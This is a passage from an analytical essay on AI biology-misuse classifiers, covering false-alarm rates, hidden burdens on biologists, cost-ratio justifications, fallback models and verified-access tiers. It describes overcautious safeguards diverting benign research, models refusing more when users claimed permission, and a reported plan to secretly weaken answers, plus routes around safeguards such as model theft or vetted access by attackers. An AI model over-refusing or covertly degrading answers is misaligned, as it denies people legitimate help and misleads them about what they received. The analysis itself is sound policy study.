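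Anthropic could show how much each update reduces detection by running the old and new classifiers on the same secret set of harmful and dual-use requests, then publishing both detection rates and the size of the set. A sharp fall in the rate would be a warning, even though detecting dual-use content is not the same as detecting attackers. Attackers would also learn little from one overall figure about which requests get through.

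### How an average hides the burden on biologists

A system can divert less than 5% of all sessions and still divert most sessions about biology, because most people rarely ask about biology. Suppose that 2% of sessions involve biology and that the system diverts 90% of them, along with 2% of all other sessions. It would then divert 3.8% of sessions overall, but one in 50 of a programmer's sessions and nine in ten of a biologist's.

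The 85% reduction can hide the same kind of difference among people who ask about biology. If 85 of every 100 biology diversions at launch came from everyday questions and 15 from professional research, releasing all the everyday questions and none of the research questions would cut diversions by 85% without changing anything for researchers. Anthropic's description in September points in this direction. It said that the biology safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, and that research and development in the life sciences would still go to its Opus models.

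Counting by session treats a session with one diversion the same as a session with twenty. Researchers who give up on the model are no longer counted, which makes the average look better. Separate rates for patients, students, clinicians and laboratory researchers would show which groups are most affected. Comparing Anthropic's safeguards with another developer's would require the same breakdown and a common definition of a false alarm.

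### Whether the broad filter was justified

Anthropic's argument depends on timing as well as the size of the possible harm. It did not yet have a precise biology filter in June, and it says waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus 100% of the time. Compared with no release, a biologist whose question goes to Opus loses almost nothing, and everyone else gains a better model.

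A large enough harm can also justify a very broad filter on its own. With the running example's cost ratio of 100,000, flagging 90% of harmless cases minimises expected cost only if about 4% of cases are true. If a miss could lead to a pandemic, while a false alarm usually means a somewhat worse answer, a ratio of a billion might be more reasonable. The same filter would then minimise expected cost at a prevalence of about 1 in 240,000.

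However, the comparison with a delay leaves out the harmful requests that the filter misses. An unreleased model can't help an attacker, so whether releasing early was better than waiting depends on the miss rate as well as the benefit to ordinary users. The argument from timing also weakens as the months pass, so it is a weaker justification for diverting drug researchers in November than for using a crude filter in June.

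Biologists' best counterargument comes from Anthropic's own statements. The company believes AI can do the most good in biology and medicine, and reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its drug design work about tenfold. A researcher who gets the weaker model because of a false alarm may lose much of that speed. If this delays a treatment, the false alarm harms patients as well as annoying a user, and a cost ratio of a billion is hard to defend.

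The filter may also do the least against some of the attackers who prompted Anthropic to widen it. In its June system card, the company acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Anthropic does not think such states are prioritizing this, and asking a public model for help is far easier than stealing it. Still, an estimate of the filter's benefit should count only the harm it can prevent, which is smaller if some attackers can get the same capabilities another way.

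Falling back to a weaker model reduces the harm of a false alarm, but less than it might appear. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports complaints that harmless requests had tripped the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then be diverted again. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. For developers who connect their own software to Fable 5, a flagged request is blocked unless they have set up a fallback.

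The benefit of fallback also depends on the weaker model. If Opus could help an attacker nearly as much as Fable, diverting the request would prevent little harm. False alarms would disrupt legitimate work more if Opus were much worse at biology. The ideal fallback model is good at ordinary science but poor at the specific steps where the stronger model's help is dangerous, which is difficult to achieve when ordinary science and those steps require the same skills.

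Anthropic at first planned to go further with some questions about building frontier AI models by weakening the answers without telling the user. After an outcry, it switched within days to diverting these requests visibly. Besides being more honest, this lets users notice and report false alarms, and their reports are an easy source of harmless cases for retraining.

### Sorting users by verified access

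The export controls that led to the June shutdown restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Verified access tries to avoid treating all users alike by using evidence about the person as well as the evidence in the request.

In 2025 Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. It has since turned this practice into a product line. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos is available only to vetted life scientists and cyber defenders, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

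OpenAI uses a similar design. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted version of the company's services after a review that includes their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Vetting changes the prevalence within each group. Suppose that 50,000 of the running example's daily cases come from biologists, whose harmless requests resemble dangerous ones and have a mean score of 2. A threshold of 1.5 flags 69% of these, or about 34,600 a day. If vetting lowers the group's prevalence to 1 in 10 million, one true case arrives every 200 days on average. Removing the filter for these users then reduces the daily loss from false alarms by about 34,600 units and increases the expected daily loss from misses by fewer than 500.

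For this group, removing the filter is better than keeping the threshold at 1.5 when prevalence is below about 1 in 135,000. If 1 in 1,000 requests from applicants would be true cases without vetting, the vetting has to admit malicious applicants less than 1/135 as often as honest ones to reach that level, assuming that malicious and honest applicants each send the same number of requests per person. Admitting every honest applicant and rejecting 99% of the malicious ones would not be enough.

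Attackers also have more reason to apply for vetted access than to ask the public model, because approval gives them the less restricted version. Those who get in may have the skill and equipment to use it. If a miss in the vetted group were ten times as harmful, the break-even prevalence would fall to about 1 in 1.35 million. Developers therefore still need to monitor users after verifying them, because their credentials may be stolen or their intentions may change.

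A credential is still better evidence than a statement in the prompt. Anyone can type that they have permission, and the models in the cyber-defence competition refused more often when students said so. An identity check or a laboratory's biosafety record is harder to fake, so it can justify a higher threshold.

Sorting users can make things worse for honest people who remain on the public version. If four fifths of legitimate biology researchers move to the verified version and no attackers do, the share of the remaining research requests that come from attackers rises almost fivefold. Under the expected-cost rule, the public filter should then be stricter. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a foreign scientist could face that stricter filter with no way to prove their work was harmless.
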